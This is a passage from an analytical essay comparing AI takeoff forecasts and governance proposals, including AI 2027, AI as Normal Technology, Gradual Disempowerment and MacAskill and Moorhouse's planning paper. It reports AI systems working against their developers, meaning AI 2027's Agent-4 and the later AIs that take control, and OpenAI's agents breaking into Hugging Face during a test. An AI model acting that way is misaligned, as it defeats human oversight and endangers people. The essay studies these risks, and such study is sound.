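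Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a similar case on 12 September in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for slowing down to gain an extra year or two. Altman agreed almost at once. The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). This is some evidence for the 2023 argument that coordination is easier while there are few leading developers.

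An endorsement is not yet an agreement. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether competitors may jointly slow down, since doing so might break antitrust law. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the idea that the industry needs to slow down, and President Trump has been sceptical too.

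Many people also fear that a slowdown would let China take the lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese laboratories are six or seven months behind American ones and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. If American companies held their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have about six months less progress to copy. Limits on computing power would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If these estimates are right, the United States could slow its own companies without waiting for a treaty.

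Governments had done less by the end of 2026. In August, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) described a White House plan to vet the most advanced models before release. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors.

The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to enforce the Artificial Intelligence Act's rules on general-purpose models by demanding information, evaluating models and imposing fines. The Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, when OpenAI's best-known model was GPT-3, and gained these powers a month before GPT-6 Astra came out. The Act shows that a legislature can respond if it starts early and writes rules that can apply to systems nobody has built yet. But the Act does not limit how fast companies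 may improve their models, so it does not give anyone more time.

On 30 November Amodei published a second part of his essay, which proposed using federal law to slow AI's improvement of itself. According to UA.News, companies could not use a significantly stronger new model to improve later ones for about 60 to 90 days at first, with limited exceptions for safety work. He compares the mechanism to the control rods in a nuclear reactor. He also announced the delay to Anthropic's next model and said that no safety incident had caused it.

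The proposal would, in effect, set a minimum for Ord's generation time, the wait between one AI and its successor. A 90-day wait would allow at most four stronger generations in a year, and a 60-day wait at most six. The rule would therefore prevent a true runaway as long as companies obeyed it, but it would not keep each step small. In Ord's example, ability rises sharply even though the generation time never changes.

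Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied a few hours later with a different proposal. They want a ceiling on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and developers could raise it as safety methods improve. Before moving up a level, a company would have to show that it had reliable protection against the next level's risks. They suggest measuring a model's intelligence by its perplexity, a score for how well it predicts text.

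Yudkowsky's 2021 objection to forecasting from this score also applies to a ceiling on it, since a model just below the limit might already have the ability the limit was meant to prevent. Pachocki has acknowledged that laboratories calculate the score differently, so their results are hard to compare.

The two companies also differ on enforcement. Amodei wants federal law to let a regulator ban the release of a model that proves too dangerous. Altman and Brockman did not say what part the government should play or what would happen to a company that exceeded the ceiling.

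## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology as forecasts

Altman's plan for a gradual takeoff contains few forecasts, but two works published in April 2025 contain many. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story in which AI develops from an unreliable assistant into superintelligence by the end of 2027. *AI as Normal Technology*, published twelve days later by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), argues that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity and the internet did, with people in control throughout.

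AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and his co-authors, extends trends in computing power, algorithmic progress and benchmark scores, while Narayanan and Kapoor's AI as Normal Technology bases its forecast on how long people have taken to put past inventions to use.

### Why adoption takes decades

Narayanan and Kapoor offer "AI is normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and advice on how to treat it. They count electricity as a normal technology, so a normal technology can have large effects. They object to treating AI as a separate species that acts on its own, and argue that its effects depend on what people and institutions do with it.

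The prediction depends on distinguishing three processes. Invention produces new methods and abilities, such as a better language model. Innovation turns them into products, such as a code editor with a model built in. Diffusion is the spread of those products, from individuals trying them to whole organisations changing how they work. Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, applies the distinction to legal research. In that field, a model that can summarise a judgment would be an invention, and a tool that lawyers can trust to cite real cases would be an innovation. Diffusion would happen firm by firm, as partners, insurers and courts decided what to allow.

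Narayanan's slides for the World Bank, *AI as Normal Technology*, describe speed limits at each stage. Self-driving cars show the limit on innovation. A car that drives well in most conditions can still kill people in the rest, so developers need experience on real roads, and they can collect it only as fast as safety allows. Factory electrification shows the limit on diffusion. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large motor, left the machines where they were, and gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the flow of work.

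AI's adoption can look fast or slow depending on the measure. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, an essay by a critic, quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's own figures that 40% of American adults had used generative AI but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours, or 12 to 84 minutes of a 40-hour week. Reaching 40% of adults is a very quick start for a new technology, but at an hour or so a week it has not yet changed how most firms operate.

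None of this requires AI's abilities to improve slowly or smoothly. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "AGI is not a milestone", because no threshold of ability brings sudden effects on society. Even if a model improved greatly overnight, hospitals would still take years to change their procedures. Their argument therefore supports step 3, that institutions have time to respond, without relying on step 1, that capability rises without large jumps. The jumps in benchmark scores in 2026 thus weaken it less than they weaken Christiano's version.

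### People in control

"AI as Normal Technology" endorses step 4 more openly than any other work in the debate. It predicts continuity between past and future, including in "the role of institutions in shaping this trajectory" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can make AI more capable without giving it more power, meaning access to the money, machines and permissions it would need to change the world. Companies already restrict what software can access, record what it does and require a person to approve important actions. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of specifying tasks for AI and checking the results. They also think firms have a commercial reason to keep control, since a system that ignores instructions is a bad product.

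The commercial incentive can also work the other way, because checking is slow and a firm that checks less may beat one that checks more. Ordinary security also failed in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI regained control and changed its methods, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict, but those agents were far from superintelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy advice follows from their forecast. According to oliviahelens in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, they want governments to make reducing uncertainty a main goal and to rely on resilience against catastrophic risks. Resilience is the ability to absorb unforeseen shocks. Against AI-assisted hacking, for example, a resilient society would find and fix its own software flaws faster and make sure hospitals could work offline, while a restrictive society would try to keep the strongest models away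 from hackers. Narayanan and Kapoor think that drastic restrictions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turned out to be normal. According to Jotwell, this objection does not extend to laws against present harms, such as deepfakes and job losses.

Resilience needs much less foresight than step 5 offers, because a government can strengthen its hospitals without knowing what will threaten them. Narayanan and Kapoor give the fullest defence of the claim that present institutions will persist, but they do not promise that anyone can foresee the result. Their *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published that September, has a section headed "Normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable".

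### A scenario written month by month

Kokotajlo had left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, deciding what would happen up to mid-2025, then what would follow from that, and so on to the end. They then discarded the draft and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 readers.

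AI 2027 follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and its Chinese rival DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The authors measure this speedup by how much faster algorithms improve than they would if people worked without AI.

| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Speed of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1, a good but scatterbrained programmer | 1.5 times |
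| January 2027 | Agent-2, nearly as good as top research engineers | 3 times |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, which does all coding better than people | 4 times |
| June 2027 | Agent-3, with people adding little | 10 times |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better than any person at AI research | About 50 times |

In AI 2027, the "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and starts the fastest part of the feedback. AI 2027 dates each later milestone by estimating how long people alone would take to reach it, then shortening that time according to how much AI speeds up the work. If people needed five years for a step and AI sped up the work 20-fold, the step would take three months. By this method, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, nine months after the superhuman coder.

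AI 2027 includes limits on this process. In March 2027 OpenBrain has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder, each working 30 times as fast as a person. Algorithms improve only four times as fast, however, because experiments need computing power and somebody has to choose good ones. In June algorithms improve ten times as fast, but overall progress is only about five times faster, since roughly half of normal progress comes from adding computing power, which AI does not yet accelerate.

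AI 2027 calls its forecast for 2025 and 2026, which mostly extends straight trend lines, "substantially more grounded" than the rest. From 2027, AI changes the pace of its own development, so the trends are no longer straight. AI 2027 estimates that the year's progress, from nearly matching a research engineer to surpassing people at everything, could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, which means it could take anywhere from ten weeks to five years.

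The story then splits when researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against the company, and a committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it. In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using it, later AIs take control, and they kill almost everyone by 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4 and goes back to systems whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain then builds a superintelligence that obeys the committee, which leaves a handful of people with extraordinary power. The authors wrote this second ending to show a more hopeful outcome from roughly the same premises.

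Up to the committee's decision, both versions have the same computing power, algorithms and institutions. Someone who forecast all of these correctly would still not know which version to expect.

### Where the two accounts collide

Much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about hospitals and factories could be true in the world of *AI 2027*. In that scenario, the American military adopts AI slowly because of its procurement rules, and OpenBrain keeps its best systems to itself. The feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research, needs only one company to adopt AI for its own research. That company writes the software, employs the users and needs no regulator's permission.

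Slow adoption across the economy is therefore poor evidence against *AI 2027*. The better test is whether research inside AI companies speeds up. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that speed limits apply to invention as well as use. According to their guide, a middle ground is hard to find because the two groups have different assumptions about how technology and society affect each other. If AI can learn what it needs from experiments on a company's own computers, an intelligence explosion can begin before most people have changed how they work. If it needs long experience of the outside world, slow adoption will also slow invention.

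### How *AI 2027* has fared

In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded their own predictions for 2025. According to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), measurable progress had been at about 65% of the predicted pace, and most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule.

| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
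| Leading company's annual rate of revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The coding score started at 72%, so it rose by only about a fifth of the predicted amount. Some of the other successful predictions were easy to get right. The authors concede that several statements, such as the description of how companies train models to follow a written specification, were already true when they published.

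At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from publication to the start of 2027 become 32 (21 divided by 0.65), which leads to late 2027. The 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51, which leads to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the authors moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

The average obscures the number that matters most to AI 2027's argument. The blog Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to research speed was only 17% of the prediction. Without that contribution there is no intelligence explosion, however fast revenue grows. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue was further ahead than the grading had shown and that company valuations had since caught up. That is a fair correction, but it does not address the shortfall in research speed. The authors attributed that shortfall mainly to having overestimated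 how much AI was helping when they began.

The narrow lead among companies also makes AI 2027's hopeful ending harder to reach from the real 2026 than from the one in the scenario. A company nine months ahead can pause for a few months and remain in front, but one two months ahead probably can't.

In April 2026 an independent reader counted 53 predictions in the scenario and rated 27 of them confirmed, ahead or on track (*AI 2027 Tracker*, 2026). Four were behind, 13 were "emerging", and nine could not yet be tested. The scenario was right nearly always if the "emerging" predictions count as correct, and about half the time if they don't. By August, events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead.

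Their forecasts of when AI would automate coding moved much more than this.

| Published | Forecast for automated coding |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | March 2027 in the scenario, though Lifland's own median was 2030 |
| December 2025 | May 2031 in a revised model |
| February 2026 | 2029 for Kokotajlo, the early 2030s for Lifland |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 for Kokotajlo |

The rows do not measure exactly the same thing. *AI 2027* used the year its writers considered the single most likely, and their medians were later. The December date is a model's output, reported in Japanese by 一色 (2026) in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, which also gives July 2034 for superintelligence. The milestone changed too. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines it as the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Even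 Kokotajlo's median moved by about a year and a half in one quarter.

Critics thought the winter revision had discredited the scenario. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a Romanian report based on *The Guardian*, quotes the neuroscientist Gary Marcus calling the scenario a work of fiction. It also quotes Malcolm Murray, an AI risk specialist, who thought people were beginning to see that enormous inertia in the real world would delay social change.

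On 10 November 2026, after METR reported on the pace of work inside Anthropic, the AI Futures Project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi still puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, but thinks anyone who rules out superintelligence that year is clearly mistaken. He also reports that Christiano, who made the 2018 case for slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress and thinks AIs might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano has called for a pause.

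Epoch AI's Capabilities Index rose in fairly small steps from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra, but the expected date moved from 2027 into the 2030s and back in 19 months. Advisers would have told a legislature in December 2025 that it had about five years, and eleven months later that it might have one year.

### How *AI as Normal Technology* has fared

Nobody can grade Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast in the same way, because they gave few dates. They predicted that AI's effects will unfold over decades, and the first two years can't prove that wrong.

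Some evidence supports "AI as Normal Technology". In a randomised trial by METR, experienced open-source programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Those tools did well on benchmarks, so the result fits Narayanan's warning that tests of a model do not show whether a product is useful. Later evidence is less favourable. Anthropic's technical staff said in a survey that AI had doubled their coding speed, though people are poor judges of this. The AI Futures Project adds that doubling coding speed speeds up research as a whole by much less, because experiments still wait for computing power.

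The rise in AI companies' revenue also suggests that customers are adopting products faster than the history of electricity would imply. It does not show that they have reorganised their work, which Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be the slowest stage.

The critic oliviahelens thinks "AI as Normal Technology" is probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But she objects that, on her reading, it moves from the claim that effects arrive gradually to the claim that AI is continuous with past technologies, and from there to the claim that AI is normal. She argues that effects may arrive gradually only at first, and that a predictable change need not be continuous. Her objection addresses the weakest part of the paper's case, since every example it uses is a technology that could not take part in its own improvement.

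一色 knew the technology behind ChatGPT well, so in 2022 he saw it as an extension of existing work and thought the excitement was overdone. He later recognised it as a turning point. People who best understand how smoothly a technology has developed may be slow to notice when its effects on society have changed.

### What forecasters get right

Other forecasters have had a similar record. At the start of 2025, the AI Digest, a project that explains AI trends, asked people to predict that year's AI progress, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers. Respondents expected the best model to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by December, and it scored 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading companies by about half. Still, they had the direction and rough scale of both right a year ahead.

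The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year predictions, made between 2018 and 2025, as 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. The predictions are often about particular events, such as what a company or a government will do, which are harder to forecast than a trend.

The Forecasting Research Institute found in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) reports that, in the institute's April and May survey, both experts and superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records, had raised their expectations of AI's impact within nine months. Their median dates for AGI, if it arrives this century, were still 2050 and 2047 respectively. The institute counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical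 occupation. This demanding standard explains some, but not all, of the gap between these dates and Kokotajlo's.

Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, writes that Cotra and Davidson came close in forecasting how much companies would spend and how cheap computing would become. But they assumed that algorithms would improve by 30% a year, and the actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one. Cotra had said that the rate of algorithmic improvement was the number she trusted least.

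Kokotajlo's own earlier forecast, from August 2021, erred in a different way, predicting technical developments better than society's response to them. More than a year before ChatGPT, he foresaw AI that reasons in written steps, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping American controls on chip exports. He also expected AI propaganda to have a large effect on politics, but Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* author acknowledging that it "hasn’t been as effective as feared".

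### Forecasts about the world after AGI

Step 5, that people can forecast and plan for the world after AGI, requires forecasts about society, and neither text contains many testable ones. The outcome in *AI 2027* depends on the AI systems' goals. In the podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP, 2026), Lifland says these are very hard to predict. He also explains that the authors chose detail over likelihood, since every specific claim makes the whole story less probable. If a story has twenty independent turns and each is 90% likely, the chance that all of them happen is about 12%. That is reasonable for a story meant to help people think, but laws should not be based on the assumption that its ending will happen.

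A commenter on the grading of AI 2027 pointed out that its authors can check their predictions about benchmarks and revenue, but not their statements about whether a model is aligned with its makers' intentions, at least until something goes badly wrong. They therefore can't grade the scenario on alignment, which is what separates its two endings.

Narayanan and Kapoor have the opposite problem, because they deny that AGI marks a boundary and so have no separate forecast of what lies beyond it. They do predict that people will supervise AI in most workplaces and that today's kinds of institution will govern it. Job counts could support the first prediction for years without showing whether it would hold once AI was better at supervising than people. Knowing that adoption will be slow also doesn't show what it will lead to. Someone who correctly guessed in 1882 that electricity would take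 forty years to transform factories would not have known that it would also bring broadcasting.

Plans have nonetheless followed both *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls the least bad plan it knows of, and it has since proposed ways of pacing AI development by controlling computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor would prefer resilience, and regard drastic restrictions as harmful if AI is a normal technology. thezvi argues that a plan is bad if it needs more time than a 2027 timeline allows, or if it fails when the crucial events take longer. Limits on computing power alone fail the second test, because their cost rises every year the danger doesn't appear. Resilience is weak on the first test because it takes years to build.

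In November the AI Futures Project proposed that companies disclose, in a form outsiders can verify, how they divide their computing power between research and other uses. This measure could suit both groups. A sharp shift towards AI-run research would be an early sign of the feedback in *AI 2027*, while the absence of such a shift would support Narayanan and Kapoor, who want governments to reduce uncertainty before they do anything drastic.

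## Two papers that separate gradual change from a plannable future

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to adopt AI slowly and today's kinds of institution to stay in charge of it. In the five-step argument, the second expectation follows from the first. Two papers from early 2025 separate these expectations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions even if AI improves without any jump. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written for Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect technology to change very fast but think people should plan for it anyway.

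### Why institutions serve people

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, though far from all of it. Kulveit and colleagues call this alignment, a word AI researchers usually apply to machines. People maintain it partly on purpose, as when they vote, strike or boycott a company. It is also maintained without anyone intending it, because states need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, and companies need staff and customers, so both have reasons to keep large numbers of people healthy and willing to take part. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence may matter more than elections do, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived without it.

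Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to workers as pay, a share that has held fairly steady for over a century. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want her money, and she has money because an employer wants her work. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could break this cycle, unlike looms and calculators, which took over particular tasks and left people to do the rest. Firms would switch to AI because they can copy it as often as their computers allow, they pay no minimum wage or social contributions for it, and a rival that skips human checks may undercut them. Some of the change would come early, since young people won't spend years training for work they expect AI to take, which leaves employers with fewer people to hire.

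People's share of the economy can shrink even as their incomes grow. Suppose people start out receiving all the income in the economy. Their total income then grows by 5% a year, while the economy, increasingly made up of AI companies trading with one another, grows by 30%. After ten years people are 63% richer, but the economy is nearly 14 times larger, so their share has fallen to about 12%. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It can become absolute wherever people and AI companies compete for the same scarce resources. If land prices rise as fast as the economy grows, people can afford only about an eighth as much land as before.

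Culture has had a cruder safeguard. In Kulveit and colleagues' account, ideas and customs compete and spread from person to person, so a creed that ruined its communities tended to die out with them. AI systems that write, recommend and repeat ideas could keep such a creed going even if the communities that held it declined. Their early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and later models from other companies would take on the same character after a few lines of prompting. The harm was small and people did most of the spreading, so the case is better evidence that such a pattern can persist than that it can do damage.

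Even a dictator depends on people, because soldiers can refuse orders and officials can stall. Kulveit and colleagues point to South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments invested in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later. AI could reduce a state's dependence on people by supplying its revenue, guards and clerks at the same time.

### A state that no longer lives on wages

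Some governments, which political scientists call rentier states, already rely on income that doesn't come from their citizens' work. The usual example is a government that sells oil. It has little need to tax, its citizens take less part in politics, and it can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI profits to have a similar effect.

In an invented example, a state taxes its people's earnings and the profits of AI companies. The companies ask for cheap electricity and building land. Agreeing would raise their profits by 2%, but it would crowd out ordinary employers and cut people's earnings by 10%. The table gives the annual effect on the treasury, in billions of euros, if tax receipts change in proportion to earnings and profits.

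| Stage | Tax from people | Tax from AI companies | Effect of agreeing to the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80 | 20 | −7.6 |
| Middle | 60 | 90 | −4.2 |
| Late | 20 | 380 | +5.6 |

At the early stage the treasury would lose €8 billion from people's taxes and gain €0.4 billion from the companies. At the late stage it would lose €2 billion and gain €7.6 billion. The treasury would gain overall once the companies pay more than five times as much tax as the people do. Revenue changes smoothly throughout, and the result doesn't depend on officials having bad motives or an AI scheming. A finance minister who used to have a budget reason to side with the citizens now has one to oppose them, though parliament can still refuse the deal and voters can still punish it for agreeing.

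The first three steps of the gradualist argument can all hold in this story. AI improved steadily, the early lay-offs warned everybody, and the legislature had years to act. It may even have acted well, by taxing AI companies and paying every citizen an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this only moves the problem, since citizens would then depend on the state for their income while the state no longer depended on them for its revenue. Step 4 holds in a weak sense, because the parliament, the tax office and the courts still exist and descend from today's. But anyone who planned on these institutions behaving as they did when they needed people would have been wrong.

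Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions can't be relied on to keep one another in check, because they can use their influence on one another for harm as easily as for good. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their money to sway governments and public attitudes. A government that regulates AI-made media to protect its citizens gains power over what they hear, and one that gives voters more direct control becomes more vulnerable to AI's influence on public opinion. Countries that hold back on AI may also lose ground to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues therefore regard limits on AI, such as rules requiring human oversight, mostly as stopgaps, and they say nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

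Kulveit and colleagues' account also weakens the reply that Vinge's horizon recedes as people approach it, because people may stop understanding the systems around them. They imagine a future in which AI drafts laws to suit other AI, until citizens cannot navigate the rules without its help, and markets move too fast for any person to take part. Citizens of that state might be less able to predict the future than people are today, even though no change was sudden.

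The decline also doesn't have to take long. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that people will gradually cede control to AGI in a way that leads to human extinction. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. This is one person's guess, but it illustrates how short a gradual decline could be.

### Would people let it happen?

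The comparison with oil is less alarming than it first appears, because oil money may make it harder for democracy to take hold without destroying established democracies. Norway was a settled democracy when it struck oil in 1969, and it has remained one. But Norway still needed its citizens to work, run its offices and serve in its army, and a state with capable AI might not.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a study of how AI hazards could develop into disasters, responds to the same scenario by focusing on income. It traces a path from lost jobs to people who cannot afford basic necessities. Much of the remedy it proposes comes late in that chain, through managing how AI enters society and making sure people can meet their needs. These measures could prevent absolute disempowerment but would do much less about relative disempowerment,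 and a state that does not need its citizens would keep paying them only as long as it wanted to.

People could instead own the AI companies and live on the dividends. As long as people own the profits, they still decide much of what the economy makes, and the danger looks more like extreme inequality than everyone losing power. Kulveit and colleagues cite a warning by Beren Millidge that ownership may not be enough. England's landed aristocrats entered the Industrial Revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs. But those entrepreneurs were human. For AI to take their place, courts would have to let it hold property, or owners would have to delegate so much that their ownership became a formality. Kulveit and colleagues think that close supervision may fail because AI would work too fast and on too large a scale for people to follow. The dispute therefore depends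 largely on whether people can use AI to supervise AI.

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a broader criticism of Kulveit and colleagues. He thinks that in their scenario technology shapes society but society hardly pushes back, and all the feedback makes matters worse as people slide towards ruin. He cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of customers who believe a bank is about to fail, withdraw their money and so cause it to fail. He argues that people will likewise respond to their beliefs about AI as well as to what it does, and that a change in those beliefs could turn them sharply against it.

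Jedlička's criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process. They answer "not necessarily" and list measures that might help. But Jedlička is right that they give conflict too small a role. Local opposition has already helped to cancel American data-centre projects, and an AI economy could not run without data centres.

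Jedlička expects the approach of AGI to cause a break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", whether or not the technology reaches the threshold people fear. He also criticises the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who expects smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption to accumulate until they cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh and Jedlička disagree about how much people can do, but both describe a smooth trend in AI that leads to a sudden change in society. If Jedlička is right, people have more power over the outcome than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, but are less able to forecast it.

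### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse base their case for planning on the speed of change. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. They estimated in 2025 that AI's research capacity was growing about 25-fold a year, because the computing power needed to run a model of a given ability fell tenfold each year while the available computing power rose 2.5-fold. If AI does 1% as much research as people do, then on that trend it would do 25% as much a year later and more than six times as much the year after that. Total research effort would rise along a smooth curve, by about a quarter in the first year and nearly sixfold in the second.

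They then ask how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into ten years. They allow for diminishing returns from duplicated work and from ideas getting harder to find. Over the past century, research effort grew by about 4% a year. Steady progress at ten times the old pace needs effort to grow at ten times the old rate, or 40% a year. It also needs a large increase at the start, because ten times the pace takes about 21.5 times as many researchers when returns diminish. Over a decade this comes to

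21.5 × 1.4¹⁰ ≈ 620

times the original effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI would far exceed this once it matched the world's human researchers. Their conservative scenario assumes that training runs have stopped growing, that AI does not speed up its own improvement, and that other trends have slowed by about 30%. AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. A century of progress in a decade therefore doesn't require a runaway feedback loop, and a continuous takeoff could produce it.

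The most doubtful assumption is that thinking can make up for slow experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that AI would design much better experiments, and that mathematics and fields that rely on simulation could advance quickly while drug trials lagged. In a footnote they test a more pessimistic assumption, that the pace of discovery rises only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times as much effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, which is still more than ten times the old pace. They concede that under this assumption the case "no longer seems clear", especially if ideas also get harder to find.

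Decisions would have to keep up with the technology. If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* cites Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations and believed a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier decision.

### What can wait for AI

Someone could reply that planning for anything except control of AI is pointless, because no other plan will matter if superintelligence escapes control, and it can solve the remaining problems if it does what people want. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this for some problems. For example, extra money spent today on searching for drugs by hand will achieve little if AI can soon search much faster. They expect nanotechnology and techniques for reshaping human preferences to come late, when people will have better advisers, so it is enough for a few experts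 to follow these technologies now.

Other problems come too early to leave to superintelligence. A small group could use moderately capable AI to seize a country or an AI company, and the superintelligence that followed would work for that group. Some opportunities to act close early. MacAskill and Moorhouse expected major new agreements on outer space by about 2027. The last significant one has stood almost unchanged for nearly sixty years. Treaties can take years to negotiate and politicians serve fixed terms, so good advice from a superintelligence may come too late to change who is in charge or which rules apply.

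Some bargains are possible only while nobody knows who will win. A country with a one-in-five chance of controlling everything after superintelligence might prefer a guaranteed fifth, because the first part of an enormous fortune is worth more to it than the last. If the benefit grows with the square root of the share, the guaranteed fifth is worth √0.2, or about 0.45, and the gamble is worth 0.2. Once a country has won, this reason to share disappears. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want rivals to make such agreements before anyone wins, though they admit the promises are very hard to make credible.

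These preparations don't require a detailed picture of the world after AGI. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that decision-makers in 1925 could not have precisely anticipated the century's challenges, and they expect the same difficulty now. They favour preparations that would help in many different futures, such as letting officials use the best AI models. They also suggest agreeing in advance on a signal that the intelligence explosion has started, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers, because a series of modest advances may never prompt people to act. MacAskill, a moral philosopher, defends the planning in step 5 while relying on very little of the forecasting, and said in an interview about the paper that he had "no clue what that good society looks like".

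MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss slowing an intelligence explosion, though a more alarmed reader objected that their paper treats one as inevitable and never proposes a pause. They suggest that a country with a strong lead would have room to move carefully, and that compulsory safety testing could reduce the peak speed. They also suggest starting the explosion earlier so that it unfolds over a longer period, which resembles OpenAI's reasoning about compute overhang.

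The same reader objected to MacAskill and Moorhouse's wish to get superintelligent help sooner, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence. They add the condition that getting it sooner should not increase other catastrophic risks, but their case still depends on control, because preparations for space law matter mainly if people keep control of AI. MacAskill has described the risk of AI takeover as high but not extremely high, between 1% and 40%, which leaves at least a 60% chance that the preparations will matter. Someone who puts the risk at 95% should value them at most a twelfth as much as he does.

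If early norms last, as MacAskill and Moorhouse argue, then bad ones may last too. They discuss rights for digital beings as one difficult case. An AI that can own property and bring lawsuits has less reason to deceive people or seize power, but the two warn that such rights might speed up gradual disempowerment.

### Did belief in a gradual takeoff lead people to plan?

People were planning for advanced AI before the gradual view began to gain ground in about 2018, so that view may not have caused the several plans that followed. Bostrom argued in 1998 that people could forecast the world after a very fast singularity, and Vinge listed scenarios for planning while expecting a hard takeoff. Recent planners also disagree widely about how fast takeoff will be.

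| Planner | Expected pace | Main reason for the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, 2023 | Perhaps slow at first, then quick | People adapt better in small steps |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Gradual | Institutions may stop needing people |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025 | A century of progress in a decade | Some decisions cannot wait for AI's help |
| Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025 | Decades | People take a long time to adopt technologies |
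| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Fast, perhaps from 2027 | An intelligence explosion could escape control |

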